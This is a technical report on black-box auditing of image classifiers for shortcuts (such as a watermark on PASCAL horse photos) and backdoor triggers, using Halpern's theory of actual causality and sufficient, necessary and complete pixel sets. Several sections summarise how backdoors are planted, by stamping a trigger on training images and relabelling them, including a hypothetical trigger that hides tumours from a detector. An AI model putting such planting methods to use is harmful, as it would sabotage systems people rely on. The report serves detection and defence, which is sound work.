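# Using actual causality to detect shortcuts and backdoor triggers in image classifiers

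## Shortcuts, backdoors and what an auditor can see

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "horse", "car" or "stop sign". Most are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples and sometimes learn something their makers didn't intend. A classifier can label a photograph "horse" because of a copyright notice in the corner. Somebody can also plant a rule during training that makes the classifier give a particular answer whenever a certain sticker appears, whatever else the picture shows. A classifier with either fault can still do very well in ordinary tests.

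An auditor can look for shortcuts and backdoors by hiding parts of an image and checking whether the classifier's answer changes. Repeating this check, which requires only the classifier's answers, can identify small sets of pixels that are sufficient for the answer and small sets whose removal changes it. The definitions of these sets come from the theory of actual causality, which philosophers and computer scientists use to study what it means for one particular event to have caused another.

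*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a network as a function that turns an image x into a vector y of probabilities, one for each of m classes. The network labels the image with the class i that has the largest y_i, called the top-1 label. That probability is the classifier's confidence, which can be high even when the label is wrong.

### A watermark on horse photographs

In this report, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for the resulting decision rule, which does well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions such as real use.

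The best-documented case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs labelled with twenty kinds of object. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on it by computing how much each pixel contributed to the score for each picture. One was a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises local edge patterns and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The other was a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. On horse pictures, the network's score came mainly from the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's score came mainly from the lower left corner, where some of the photographs had a copyright tag.

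About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the pictures were collected automatically from the photo site Flickr, where horse photographs very often had a watermark, and neither the benchmark's organisers nor its participants noticed for years. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised a horse, while the neural network's answer stayed the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

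Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that people around 1900 believed could count. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans relied on subtle facial expressions of his questioners and failed when he could not see a face. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) dates the discovery of the watermark to work by Lapuschkin and others in 2016, and repeats the experiment with a different kind of model, which learns to flag unusual images. With horses as the unusual class, that model also gave high scores to the watermarks, and to bars, grids and fences, so the problem lies at least partly in the data. Lapuschkin and colleagues think their neural network avoided this problem because ImageNet had already taught it what horses and similar animals look like.

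A classifier that relies on watermarks to recognize horses is fairly harmless, but the same kind of shortcut occurs in medicine. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, mention a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that relied on markers specific to each hospital. Pneumonia rates also differed between hospitals, so the markers were correlated with the disease.

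### A sticker on road signs

A backdoor is a planted rule that makes a model give a chosen label whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, adds the conditions that the model behaves normally without the trigger and that inputs of any class get the same target label with it. In Wang's slides for the paper, stop, yield and do-not-enter signs are all labelled "speed limit" when they carry the trigger.

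That condition about any class distinguishes a backdoor from an adversarial example, which is a small change computed to fool the model on one particular image. The change generally has no effect on other images, and it works on a model that nobody has tampered with.

Anyone who controls a classifier's training can easily plant a backdoor. The attacker picks a trigger and a target label, stamps the trigger on a random portion of the training pictures, changes their labels to the target, and trains as usual. Wang and colleagues did this to a classifier that sorts German traffic signs into 43 classes, using a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the corner of a 32-by-32 picture as the trigger. In tests, the model gave the target label to 97.40% of pictures with the square. It classified 96.51% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 96.83% for a clean model with the same design.

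Gu and colleagues had published an early demonstration in 2017, in which a narrower rule made the model classify stop signs bearing a trigger as speed-limit signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. Each worked on more than 90% of stop signs. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that a physical sticker can work, but it is little evidence of how reliably. Most of the evidence in both papers comes from triggers that the experimenters added digitally.

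### Why test accuracy reveals neither

The usual check on a classifier is its accuracy on a test set of pictures it did not see in training. The test set normally comes from the same source as the training set, so it can contain the same shortcut. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the PASCAL test set also had the tag, so a model that relied on the tag could score well on them.

The published scores gave little sign of the shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues report average precision, which measures from 0 to 100 how well a model ranks the pictures of a class above all others. On "horse", the older Fisher vector model scored 80.45 and the neural network 81.60, which was not a statistically significant difference. Across all twenty classes, the Fisher vector model was clearly worse, at 59.99 against 72.12, so a reader would have counted horses among its strengths.

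A test set fails to reveal a backdoor for the opposite reason, since none of its pictures contains the trigger. Gu and colleagues describe a customer who outsources a model's training and accepts the model if its accuracy on private test pictures reaches some target. Their road-sign model without a backdoor averaged 90.0% over its classes, and the three with stop-sign backdoors averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (2019) reports an average accuracy of 99.4% on clean test pictures across 4,000 traffic-sign models, half of which had backdoors. A larger test set of the same kind would not have helped in either case.

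### What the two faults have in common

In these examples, a small region that should not matter decides the label. Shortcuts and backdoors also arise in similar ways during training. Wang and colleagues put their trigger on 10% to 20% of the training images, always with the target label. In that training set, the white square predicts the target class much as the copyright tag predicts "horse", and the training procedure cannot distinguish an accidental correlation from a planted one. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats triggers as a special case of superficial correlations in training data.

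Shortcuts and backdoors differ in intent. Nobody wanted the PASCAL model to depend on a watermark, whereas an attacker chooses the trigger and has every reason to hide it. They therefore also differ in how often the feature appears. The watermark was on one horse picture in five, but Wang and colleagues chose the shape and colour of their square so that it would not occur naturally in any input.

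Backdoors and shortcuts also differ in how widely they work, though less sharply than the definitions suggest. The kind of backdoor that Wang and colleagues describe overrides every class. A shortcut is not designed to do this, and may change the prediction only when the rest of the picture already fits. In the sports car example, a watermark did override a plainly different object, but the car stood on a lush green meadow, which may have contributed. Repeating the test with a car in a city street would help show whether the meadow mattered. An attacker can also limit a backdoor trigger to some classes, as Gu and colleagues did with stop signs.

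The region the classifier relies on can be large. The Fisher vector model recognised boats mostly by the water beneath them, and some backdoor triggers are faint patterns across the whole picture.

### The auditor's position

Suppose an auditor has to judge a classifier that another party trained, and has only black-box access to it. The auditor can submit images and read the label, and sometimes the confidence, but cannot see the network's weights, gradients or activations. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) uses "white-box" for free access to every layer, and "grey-box" for access to some extra information such as the gradient, which measures how the score would respond to a slight change in each pixel. The paper points out that a proprietary system may reveal nothing beyond the top-1 label.

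Much of the research on backdoors assumes access that an auditor who can only send pictures and read answers doesn't have. In Wang and colleagues' work, the defender has the trained network itself and uses its gradients to reconstruct, for each class, the smallest patch that would make the network assign every picture to that class. Gu and colleagues examined the internals of one of their road-sign models and found groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present.

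The auditor also has some pictures, and a shortcut is likely to appear in them. If one horse photograph in five has a watermark, a random sample of twenty horse photographs will include at least one watermark about 99% of the time. A trigger may not appear in any of the pictures, and the auditor can't realistically guess it. A 4 by 4 patch fits into a 32 by 32 picture in only 841 places, but its sixteen pixels can form more than 10^115 different full-colour patterns. This count somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because a model may also respond to patterns that resemble the trigger. Wang and colleagues reconstructed patches that differed from the originals and worked just as well, but they had gradients to guide the search.

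An auditor who has a picture containing the trigger is in a far better position, because the task is then to locate the pattern within that picture. Such a picture might be available if, for example, a car's camera misread a sign and someone kept the frame.

### Three questions for an audit

"Does this classifier have a shortcut or a backdoor?" runs together several questions that need different evidence:

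1. Does this patch decide the label of this image?
2. Does the model depend on the patch in general?
3. Is the model free of such dependence?

A few edits can reveal a lot about why a classifier gives a single image its label. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from one horse photograph, the classifier no longer labelled it a horse. This shows that the tag affected the label of that photograph, although the result may depend on what the editor puts in the tag's place.

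General dependence is a matter of how often a model relies on a feature. The 97.40% for the white square measures this as the share of test pictures that changed to the target label. For the watermark, Lapuschkin and colleagues averaged their pixel scores over the whole class and also grouped similar score maps together. They found four ways in which the Fisher vector model arrived at "horse". Two relied on the watermark, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. A third relied on a horse with its rider, and the fourth on hurdles and other riding equipment. So the model depended on the watermark in only some of the horse pictures. Hinns and Martens (2024) argue in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* that confirming a shortcut from explanations of single images takes a great many of them, so they count label changes over a whole collection.

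Showing that a classifier is free of such dependence is much harder, because the claim covers every patch, including those nobody has thought of. The neural network in the horse experiment passed the watermark test but relied on a different shortcut. It accepted only square inputs, so the experimenters had padded the borders of the pictures, and on aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use the blue border as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected pixel maps for all twenty classes by hand, and found it only through the automatic grouping. Grouping might not have revealed a backdoor, because a trigger that is absent from the pictures does not show up in their explanations.

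### Heat maps and tested sets of pixels

An explanation is local when it applies to only one image, and global when it concerns a whole class or the whole model. It is post hoc when the method works on a finished model that was not designed to be explainable. Chockler and colleagues' tool ReX produces local, post hoc explanations with black-box access to the model. Because these explanations are local, each one addresses the question about one patch in one image.

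Most methods present a local explanation as a heat map, a picture in which warmer colours mark more important pixels. The meaning of "important" varies by method. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network and divides the score f(x) among the pixels, so that their shares R_p satisfy Σ R_p = f(x). This requires access to the model's internals. LIME and RISE are two well-known black-box methods. LIME cuts the image into segments, runs the model on altered versions of the image, and fits a simpler model to the outputs. The simpler model's weights become the heat map. RISE covers random parts of the image and gives each pixel the model's average score over the trials in which that pixel was visible. Chockler and colleagues rightly object that these methods share no definition of an explanation, which makes their outputs hard to compare.

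A heat map ranks the regions of an image by their importance to the classifier's label. If the corner with the watermark is red and the horse is orange, we still don't know whether the corner alone would have produced the label "horse", or whether the label would have changed without it. In the PASCAL case, the heat map led to the suspicion that the classifier relied on the watermark, and tests on edited photographs confirmed it. Unlike the heat map, these tests required only black-box access.

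ReX also ranks pixels, but its final output is a set of pixels that it has tested on the classifier. It keeps those pixels, masks all the others, and checks that the top-1 label is unchanged. Anyone with access to the model and the same masking values can repeat the check with one query. In Chockler and colleagues' experiments, the sets averaged between 3% and 5% of the image, and the set for one photograph of a ladybird was less than 1%. If such a set consisted of a copyright tag and no part of the horse, the auditor would know that the tag was enough to produce the label on that picture, under that masking. The auditor would not know whether the label needed the tag, because the horse might also have been enough on its own.

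## An image classifier as a causal model

If a copyright tag and a horse in an image are each enough for a classifier to label it "horse", removing only one leaves the label unchanged. An auditor who tested each removal separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Lawyers face the same problem when two people each do enough to cause the same damage, and the theory of actual causality offers a way to handle it.

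Halpern (2015) contrasts general claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", with claims about particular events, such as that David got cancer last year because he had smoked heavily for 30 years (*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*). Actual causality concerns particular events, so it covers whether a patch determined the label of one image. The question of whether a model depends on the patch in general is closer to the claim about smoking.

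### Variables, equations and interventions

A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and equations. The equations determine the values of the endogenous variables. The exogenous variables stand for everything outside the model, and a context u assigns a value to each of them. Halpern considers only models without feedback loops, so solving the equations in order for a given context yields a single value for each variable.

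An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and discards its equation. Structural equations therefore differ from ordinary algebraic ones. Suppose X = U + Y, with U = 2 and Y = 3, so X is 5. An intervention that sets X to 9 leaves Y at 3, because Y influences X and not the other way round.

In the definitions below, (M, u) ⊨ φ means that the statement φ is true in model M and context u, and (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′]φ means that φ would be true in that model and context if X were set to x′.

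### Two rocks and one bottle

The traditional "but-for" test counts A as a cause of B if B would not have happened without A. Halpern illustrates its failure with a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy had not thrown, so her throw fails the but-for test even though it broke the bottle.

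The usual model of the story has five variables, each 0 or 1. ST and BT record whether Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH whether their rocks hit the bottle, and BS whether the bottle shatters. The context settles who throws, and three equations settle the rest:

- SH = ST
- BH = BT and not SH
- BS = SH or BH

| Situation | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
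| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, and BH stays at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. Halpern's definition lets us hold BH at that actual value while we change Suzy's throw, and then the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock still hits if he doesn't throw, and holding other variables at their actual values can't prevent that. In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) ran this example through an algorithm that lists every actual cause. It found two, Suzy's throw and her rock hitting the bottle.

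Stated generally, X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if three conditions hold, where X can be several variables at once:

- **AC1:** (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The cause and the effect both happened.
- **AC2:** There are a set W of other endogenous variables, with actual values w, and an alternative setting x′ of X such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ. Changing X, while W stays as it was, prevents the effect.
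- **AC3:** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2. Without this condition, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping the cigarette and sneezing.

If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test applied to X. Halpern and Judea Pearl's earlier definitions, from 2001 and 2005, also allowed W to take values that it did not actually have, such as Billy not throwing, so they needed a further condition to stop Billy's throw from counting as a cause. Halpern's 2015 version, which the work on image classifiers uses, is simpler. He says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any such definition is right.

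Holding BH fixed helps because the model represents whose rock hit the bottle. Some cases have no such asymmetry. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) describe an election with three voters, A, B and C, where one vote is enough for the candidate to win. Suppose A and C vote for the candidate and B abstains. Changing only A's vote or only C's makes no difference, whatever we hold fixed. The candidate loses only if both change, so the actual cause is the pair of votes, and each vote is part of a cause.

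The tag and the horse fit this pattern. Suppose either one is enough for the label, whatever the rest of the picture shows, and hiding both changes the label. Then the actual cause includes pixels from both. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) follows Halpern's convention that part of a cause is also a cause. So an auditor who calls the tag "a cause" in this sense has not shown that removing the tag alone would change the label.

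### Explanations and the contexts they cover

An actual cause belongs to one context. Halpern's definition of an explanation covers a whole set K of contexts, which can include every possible context or only those that somebody wants to consider. Under the definition as Kelly and Chockler set it out, X = x explains φ relative to K if four conditions hold:

- **EX1a:** In every context in K where X = x and φ are both true, some part of X = x belongs to an actual cause of φ, possibly together with other variables.
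- **EX1b:** (M, u′) ⊨ [X ← x]φ for every context u′ in K. Setting X to x brings about φ whatever the context.
- **EX2:** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies EX1a and EX1b.
- **EX3:** X = x and φ are both true in at least one context in K.

In the election, let K contain every combination of votes. A's vote is then an explanation of the candidate's victory, because whenever A votes, the candidate wins and A's vote is part of an actual cause. B's vote alone and C's vote alone are also explanations. So an outcome can have several explanations even when its actual cause in a particular context is a combination of votes. Chockler and Halpern expect that an image's label can also have several explanations. For example, a cat's ears and nose might explain the label "cat", and so might its tail and hind paws.

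EX1b is very hard to satisfy if K contains all possible images, because the ears and nose would have to produce the label "cat" in every one. Chockler and Halpern also use partial explanations, which come with two probabilities, α and β. α is a lower bound on how often EX1a holds among the contexts where X = x and φ are both true, and β is a lower bound on how often setting X to x brings about φ. If X is the cat's head, β is limited by the share of images that the classifier would label "cat" with the head pasted onto them. A small head might produce that label only in the original picture.

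A backdoor trigger that overrides every class should have a β close to 1. The success rate of Wang and colleagues' white square is a value of β, if we take their test pictures as the contexts.

### Labels that report an absence

Some classifiers have a label for the absence of something. A brain scan classifier might answer "tumour" or "no tumour", and it's harder to say which pixels explain "no tumour". Chockler and Halpern argue that Halpern's definition still works. An explanation of "no tumour" is a set of pixels whose values make that label very likely, and which would have to change, perhaps along with others, for the label to become "tumour".

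Tumours are rare, so if K represents the general population, almost every scan gets the label "no tumour", and even a single dark pixel comes with that label nearly all the time. If the pixel would also have to be lighter for a tumour to appear at that spot, it can score well on both α and β, even though it is a poor reason to think that a patient is healthy.

Chockler and Halpern suggest using the probabilities for patients whose doctors already suspect a tumour, and requiring α and β to be very close to 1. The explanation then has to include pixels from all the likely tumour sites. On scans where tumours look light, a grid of dark patches would also be an explanation if the gaps were too small for the smallest tumour the model can recognise. A grid would not explain "no cat", because cats come in many colours.

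They did not implement any of this. The black-box tools they discuss rank pixels by importance and build an explanation from the highest-ranked ones. But a tumour could be anywhere in the brain, so there is no obvious ranking to start from.

### One switch per pixel

In Chockler and Halpern's model, each pixel variable holds a colour and an intensity, and each context corresponds to an image. Chockler and colleagues use a simpler model for one image x and one classifier N. Each pixel has a variable V_i, which is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it is masked, meaning replaced with a value chosen in advance.

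The model has one more endogenous variable, O. It is 1 if the classifier gives the partly masked image the same top-1 label as the original, and 0 otherwise. The context sets the pixel variables and the pixel variables determine O, so the model has a depth of two. In the context u₁ every pixel is visible, so O = 1. In the context u₀ every pixel is masked, and O is normally 0.

The whole neural network is thus a single equation, however many layers it has. It can be evaluated with only black-box access, by submitting a masked image and comparing labels. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) states that, for classifiers in general, computing actual causes requires only the relation between inputs and outputs. But a traffic-sign image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 switches, which allow more than 10^308 maskings to query.

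O does not record which label replaced the original or how confident the classifier was. The causal model also has no variables for the animal in front of the camera, the photographer or the training data, so it yields only causes of the classifier's output. For example, the pixels of a copyright tag can cause the label "horse" without having anything to do with why there was a horse in the field. The causal model also does not show why the classifier learned to use the tag, since that happened during training.

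### What the simple structure allows

The set W in AC2 is unnecessary in this model because the pixels do not affect each other. In the bottle example, holding BH at 0 mattered because Suzy's throw affected whether Billy's rock hit. Masking one pixel does not change whether any other pixel is masked, so holding the others at their actual values has no effect. Every actual cause of the output is therefore a but-for cause, as long as we test sets of pixels and not only single ones.

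EX1a also becomes unnecessary. Chockler and Halpern prove that it follows from the other conditions if four things are true:

1. The variables do not affect each other.
2. Some context produces each combination of their values.
3. They include everything that directly affects the output.
4. At least one combination changes the output.

The depth-2 model meets the first three by construction. It meets the fourth if at least one masking changes the label.

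The remaining conditions are EX1b and minimality. Chockler and colleagues reduce the set of contexts to one, the fully masked image. They define an explanation as a minimal set of pixels V_exp such that (M, u₀) ⊨ [V_exp ← 1](O = 1), meaning that uncovering these pixels on an otherwise masked image restores the original label. This is weaker than an explanation that has to hold across many contexts, because it covers only one way of filling in the other pixels.

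Chockler and colleagues also prove that, when the whole image is masked, the masking of the pixels in such a set is an actual cause of the classifier not giving the original label. The proof assumes that the classifier gives the fully masked image a different label from the original. If it gives the same label, no pixels are needed to restore it, and the only explanation is the empty set.

This could matter in an audit. Suppose an attacker plants a trigger that makes the detector label scans with tumours as "no tumour", and the detector also labels a blank image "no tumour". The explanation of a triggered scan would then be empty, so it would not show the trigger. Masking the trigger on the full scan could still reveal it, because the label might change to "tumour".

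The simpler structure also makes it easier to identify causes, although the problem remains hard for sets of variables. Deciding whether a single variable is an actual cause is NP-complete in general, which means that no known method is fast in all cases. In the depth-2 model, it only requires checking whether changing that variable changes the output. For sets of variables, the general problem is DP-complete, meaning that it combines a hard search for an example with a hard proof that no example exists. Chockler and colleagues show that it is co-NP-complete in their model, so only the proof remains hard.

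An auditor can check with one query that a patch of sixteen pixels restores the label. To show that the patch is minimal, the auditor has to rule out all 65,535 smaller subsets of its pixels. Finding a minimal set is harder still, so the tool ReX computes approximate explanations.

### Whether pixels are independent

All these simplifications depend on the assumption that pixels are causally independent, so setting some of them doesn't affect the rest. Chockler and Halpern adopt it for convenience and say that "in general" it "is not true in practice". For example, if one group of pixels shows a cat's ear, the group below it should show an eye. They also give a version of the bottle story in which turning on one pixel turns off a second, and an image is labeled "active" if either is on. The first pixel is then an actual cause of the label but not a but-for cause, like Suzy's throw. They call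 for future work on explanations that account for such connections.

Chockler and colleagues defend the assumption as an accurate description of images. They argue that a classifier works on data, not on what the data represent. The pixels of a cat's ear and eye are correlated because the same cat produced both, but neither causes the other. Painting over the ear in an image file doesn't change the eye's pixels. Likewise, when a real object blocks part of the view, the rest of the photograph stays the same.

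The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they use different variables. The colours in a photograph do have common origins in the scene. The switches in the depth-2 model only record which pixels an auditor has hidden, and an auditor can hide any pixels without affecting the others. The defence therefore seems right for a test that masks parts of a file. But the masked images can still be unrealistic, and a classifier may respond strangely to a picture of a cat with a black rectangle over its ear.

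Chockler and colleagues accept that independence may not hold for models that are said to learn causes and not just correlations. They mention concept bottleneck models, which first estimate a set of human-readable concepts and then compute the label from them. Unlike switches, concepts can depend on each other. If "has a rider" and "has a saddle" are both variables, it may be unreasonable to change one without changing the other, and treating them as independent could give inaccurate results.

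### Models with dependent inputs

Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, study neural networks whose inputs do affect each other. In their running example, a bank's network rates a loan applicant as high risk. The inputs include whether the applicant's income is high and whether their expenses are high, and an equation makes expenses depend on income. If we change this applicant's income from high to low, their expenses also become low. To see the effect of income without this change in expenses, we have to hold expenses at their actual value, which we do in AC2 by including them in W.

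Strobel and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring such dependencies in a case study on the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps low-income Americans buy food. The median number of reported causes more than doubled, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious. That percentage assumes the researchers' causal model of the inputs is correct, and a different model could give a different figure. Still, it suggests that assuming independence is risky for inputs such as income and expenses, where changing one can change another.

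Their method would be difficult to apply to photographs. It takes only yes-or-no variables, and somebody has to supply the equations that connect them. The search also grows very quickly with the number of variables, because each one can belong to the candidate cause, stay fixed at its actual value or follow its equation. With 28 variables there are about 2.3 × 10^13 combinations, and Strobel and colleagues could find all the minimal causes within three minutes in models with up to 28 variables. Woydt and colleagues, whose method also lists every actual cause, report that it is practical for up to 15. Even a small traffic-sign picture has 1,024 pixels, so an exact method of this kind would need a much coarser description of the image, such as a short list of objects or regions, and a defensible account of how they affect each other.

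## Sufficient, necessary and complete sets of pixels

With one switch per pixel, an auditor can test a set of pixels by revealing only that set in a fully masked image or by hiding only that set in the whole image. The two tests can give different results for the same pixels, so Kelly and Chockler define a separate kind of set for each. They also define kinds that combine the tests or take the classifier's confidence into account.

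### Revealing a set and hiding it

A sufficient set is a minimal set of pixels V_exp that restores the original label on a fully masked image. Chockler and colleagues use such sets as explanations in ReX. They call the restoration condition, (M, u₀) ⊨ [V_exp ← 1](O = 1), EXIM1 and the minimality condition EXIM2.

A necessary set is a minimal set that satisfies a condition on the whole image, in the context u₁ where every pixel is visible:

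- **EXN1:** (M, u₁) ⊨ [V_exp ← 0](O = 0). Hiding these pixels, and no others, changes the label.

"Minimal" here means that no smaller set inside V_exp is sufficient. V_exp need not be the smallest sufficient set in the image, and one image can have several minimal sets of different sizes. In a photograph of a bus, for example, Chockler and colleagues found that the rear tyre was enough for the label "bus", and so was a different set made up of the front tyre and a small piece of the rear one.

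An invented example shows how the definitions can come apart. Suppose a photograph of a ladybird has three regions, the shell, the head and a leaf, and we always mask or reveal a region as a whole. The classifier responds as follows:

| Visible regions | Label |
|---|---|
| Shell, head and leaf | ladybird |
| Shell and head | ladybird |
| Shell and leaf | newt |
| Shell | ladybird |
| Any combination without the shell | something else |

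The shell is the only sufficient set. The shell and the head are each a necessary set, because hiding either one in the full picture changes the label. The head is necessary only in this sense, since the classifier also outputs "ladybird" for the shell alone on a blank background.

A complete set is a minimal set of pixels that gives the original label when only those pixels are revealed and changes the label when only they are hidden. In the example, the shell is a complete set.

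These definitions all refer to one or two particular contexts. A multi-context sufficient set has to work across a whole set of contexts K:

- **EXMC1:** (M, u) ⊨ [V_exp ← 1](O = 1) for every context u in K.

The set must also be minimal. EXMC1 is Halpern's condition EX1b applied to pixel switches. If K contains all eight ways of masking the three regions, the shell alone no longer satisfies EXMC1, because the classifier outputs "newt" when the leaf is visible too. The multi-context sufficient set is then the shell and the head.

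One of Kelly and Chockler's lemmas, which compares the two kinds of sufficient set, appears to be printed the wrong way round. It states that if K includes the fully masked image, every multi-context sufficient set lies inside some single-context one. But a set that works in every context also works on the fully masked image, so it satisfies EXIM1 and some minimal part of it is a single-context sufficient set. In the example, the multi-context set is the shell and head together, and it contains the shell, which is a single-context set. No single-context sufficient set in the example contains both regions, so the printed lemma is false there.

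Chockler and colleagues chose not to require a set to work whatever the rest of the image contains. They say such a requirement gives much less intuitive results for images, and cite the results of Anchors, an explanation tool with a similar aim. Their choice also makes the sets smaller and easier to test.

### What confidence adds

A sufficient set only has to make the classifier rank the original label first. With a thousand classes, a label can in principle rank first with a confidence barely above 0.1%, if the remaining confidence is spread evenly over the other classes. So a set of pixels can be sufficient even if the classifier's confidence in the label falls from nearly 100% on the whole image to just above 0.1% on the set.

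Kelly and Chockler address this with a threshold δ between 0 and 1. Let c be the classifier's confidence in its label for the whole image. A set of pixels is δ-confident if the classifier gives it the same label with a confidence of at least δ × c. If c is 0.9 and δ is 0.5, the classifier's confidence on the revealed pixels has to be at least 0.45. A δ-complete set has to meet this threshold and also be necessary.

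A 1-complete set must produce the same label as the whole image, with the same confidence. Setting δ to 1 only requires the confidence to be at least as high. These conditions differ because part of an image can receive a higher confidence than the whole.

In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, MobileNet, a compact neural network, wrongly labelled a photograph "ox". A sufficient set of pixels produced that label with a confidence of 0.18. A set that was both sufficient and necessary produced it with a confidence of 0.298, higher than for the whole photograph. They had to add more pixels to bring the confidence down to its original level.

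They call these extra pixels adjustment pixels. A 1-complete set consists of pixels that are sufficient for the label, pixels whose removal changes it, and adjustment pixels that bring the confidence to its original value. The sufficient and necessary pixels can overlap, and there may be no adjustment pixels. In the "ox" photograph, MobileNet labelled the adjustment pixels alone "picket fence".

An auditor can test these stricter conditions only if the system reports its confidence. If it returns only its top-1 label, the auditor can still look for sufficient, necessary and complete sets, but can't tell how narrowly a set meets its condition.

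### When more of the image changes the label

A classifier is monotonic if, whenever some pixels of an image are enough for a label, those pixels plus any others from the same image are also enough. Turning on more switches can then change O from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0.

Kelly and Chockler show that image classifiers can violate monotonicity. In their example, a small set of pixels from a photograph of a ladybird is enough for the label "ladybird", but adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changes the label to "newt". The caption gives the number of added pixels as 10, but the text gives it as 20. Either way, the example proves that the classifier isn't monotonic, although it doesn't show how common the problem is.

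Monotonicity matters because it connects the two kinds of test. Kelly and Chockler prove that, in a monotonic classifier, every sufficient set shares at least one pixel with every necessary set. Suppose a sufficient set S and a necessary set N had no pixels in common:

1. Revealing S on a fully masked image gives the original label.
2. Revealing everything else except N can't change that label, because the classifier is monotonic.
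3. But the resulting picture is the original with only N hidden, and its label must be different because N is necessary.

This is a contradiction, so S and N must overlap. Step 2 fails if the classifier isn't monotonic. In the invented ladybird example, the shell is a sufficient set and the head is a necessary set, and they share no pixels.

Kelly and Chockler state that a multi-context sufficient set overlaps with every necessary set for all classifiers, even those that aren't monotonic. Their proof relies on a context in which only the necessary set is hidden, so K has to include that context, as it does if it contains every possible masking. If K contains only the fully masked image, a multi-context sufficient set is the same as an ordinary one, and the ladybird example is again an exception. Under the same condition on K, any two multi-context complete sets overlap, since each contains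 a sufficient and a necessary part. Ordinary complete sets are certain to overlap only if the classifier is monotonic.

An auditor who finds that a small region is sufficient therefore can't conclude that hiding part of it would change the label, or that every necessary set includes some of it. The auditor has to test for necessity separately. If the auditor then finds a necessary set entirely outside the region, both results may still be correct, because the classifier may not be monotonic on that image.

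### Three meanings of "contrastive"

In the July 2025 version of their paper, *Causal Identification of Sufficient, Contrastive and Complete Feature Sets in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) used "contrastive" for what they call "necessary" in the February 2026 version. "Necessary" is clearer, because other researchers use "contrastive" in at least two other senses.

In logic-based work on explanation, a contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features such that changing them to some permitted values, with all other features fixed, alters the classifier's answer. A set of pixels is necessary in the masking sense only if the label changes when the auditor replaces those pixels with one particular masking value.

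Necessary sets and logic-based contrastive sets can differ greatly for photographs. Suppose a classifier with a backdoor is given an ordinary picture with an empty corner. Masking the corner may have no effect, in which case the corner contains no necessary set. But if painting the trigger there would change the label, the corner contains a contrastive set in the logic-based sense. The logic-based definition therefore covers triggers that aren't in the picture, but it also covers adversarial changes to the input of a clean classifier.

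The difference disappears if each feature has only two values, visible and masked. Masking is then the only possible change to a visible pixel, so the contrastive sets of the whole image are exactly its necessary sets.

Philosophers also speak of contrastive questions, such as why the classifier answered "colobus" rather than "guenon" for a picture of a monkey. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) uses structural causal models to express Peter Lipton's analysis of questions of the form "Why P rather than Q?" On this analysis, the answer has to relate the causes of P to the causes, or missing causes, of Q, rather than explain why P happened and separately show that Q did not.

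EXN1 doesn't name an alternative label, so any change of label satisfies it. Kelly and Chockler do report which label replaced the original. In a picture that the network ResNet50 labelled "colobus", hiding an area around the muzzle changed the label to "guenon", another kind of monkey. This is useful evidence about what separated those two labels for this network, but the same set of pixels might not help explain why the label was "colobus" and not "moped".

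*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) introduces its contrastive explanations with a question about a specific alternative prediction, but its basic definition accepts a change to any other prediction. The two are equivalent in the paper's example, a classifier that predicts whether somebody will read or skip a book, because there is only one other prediction.

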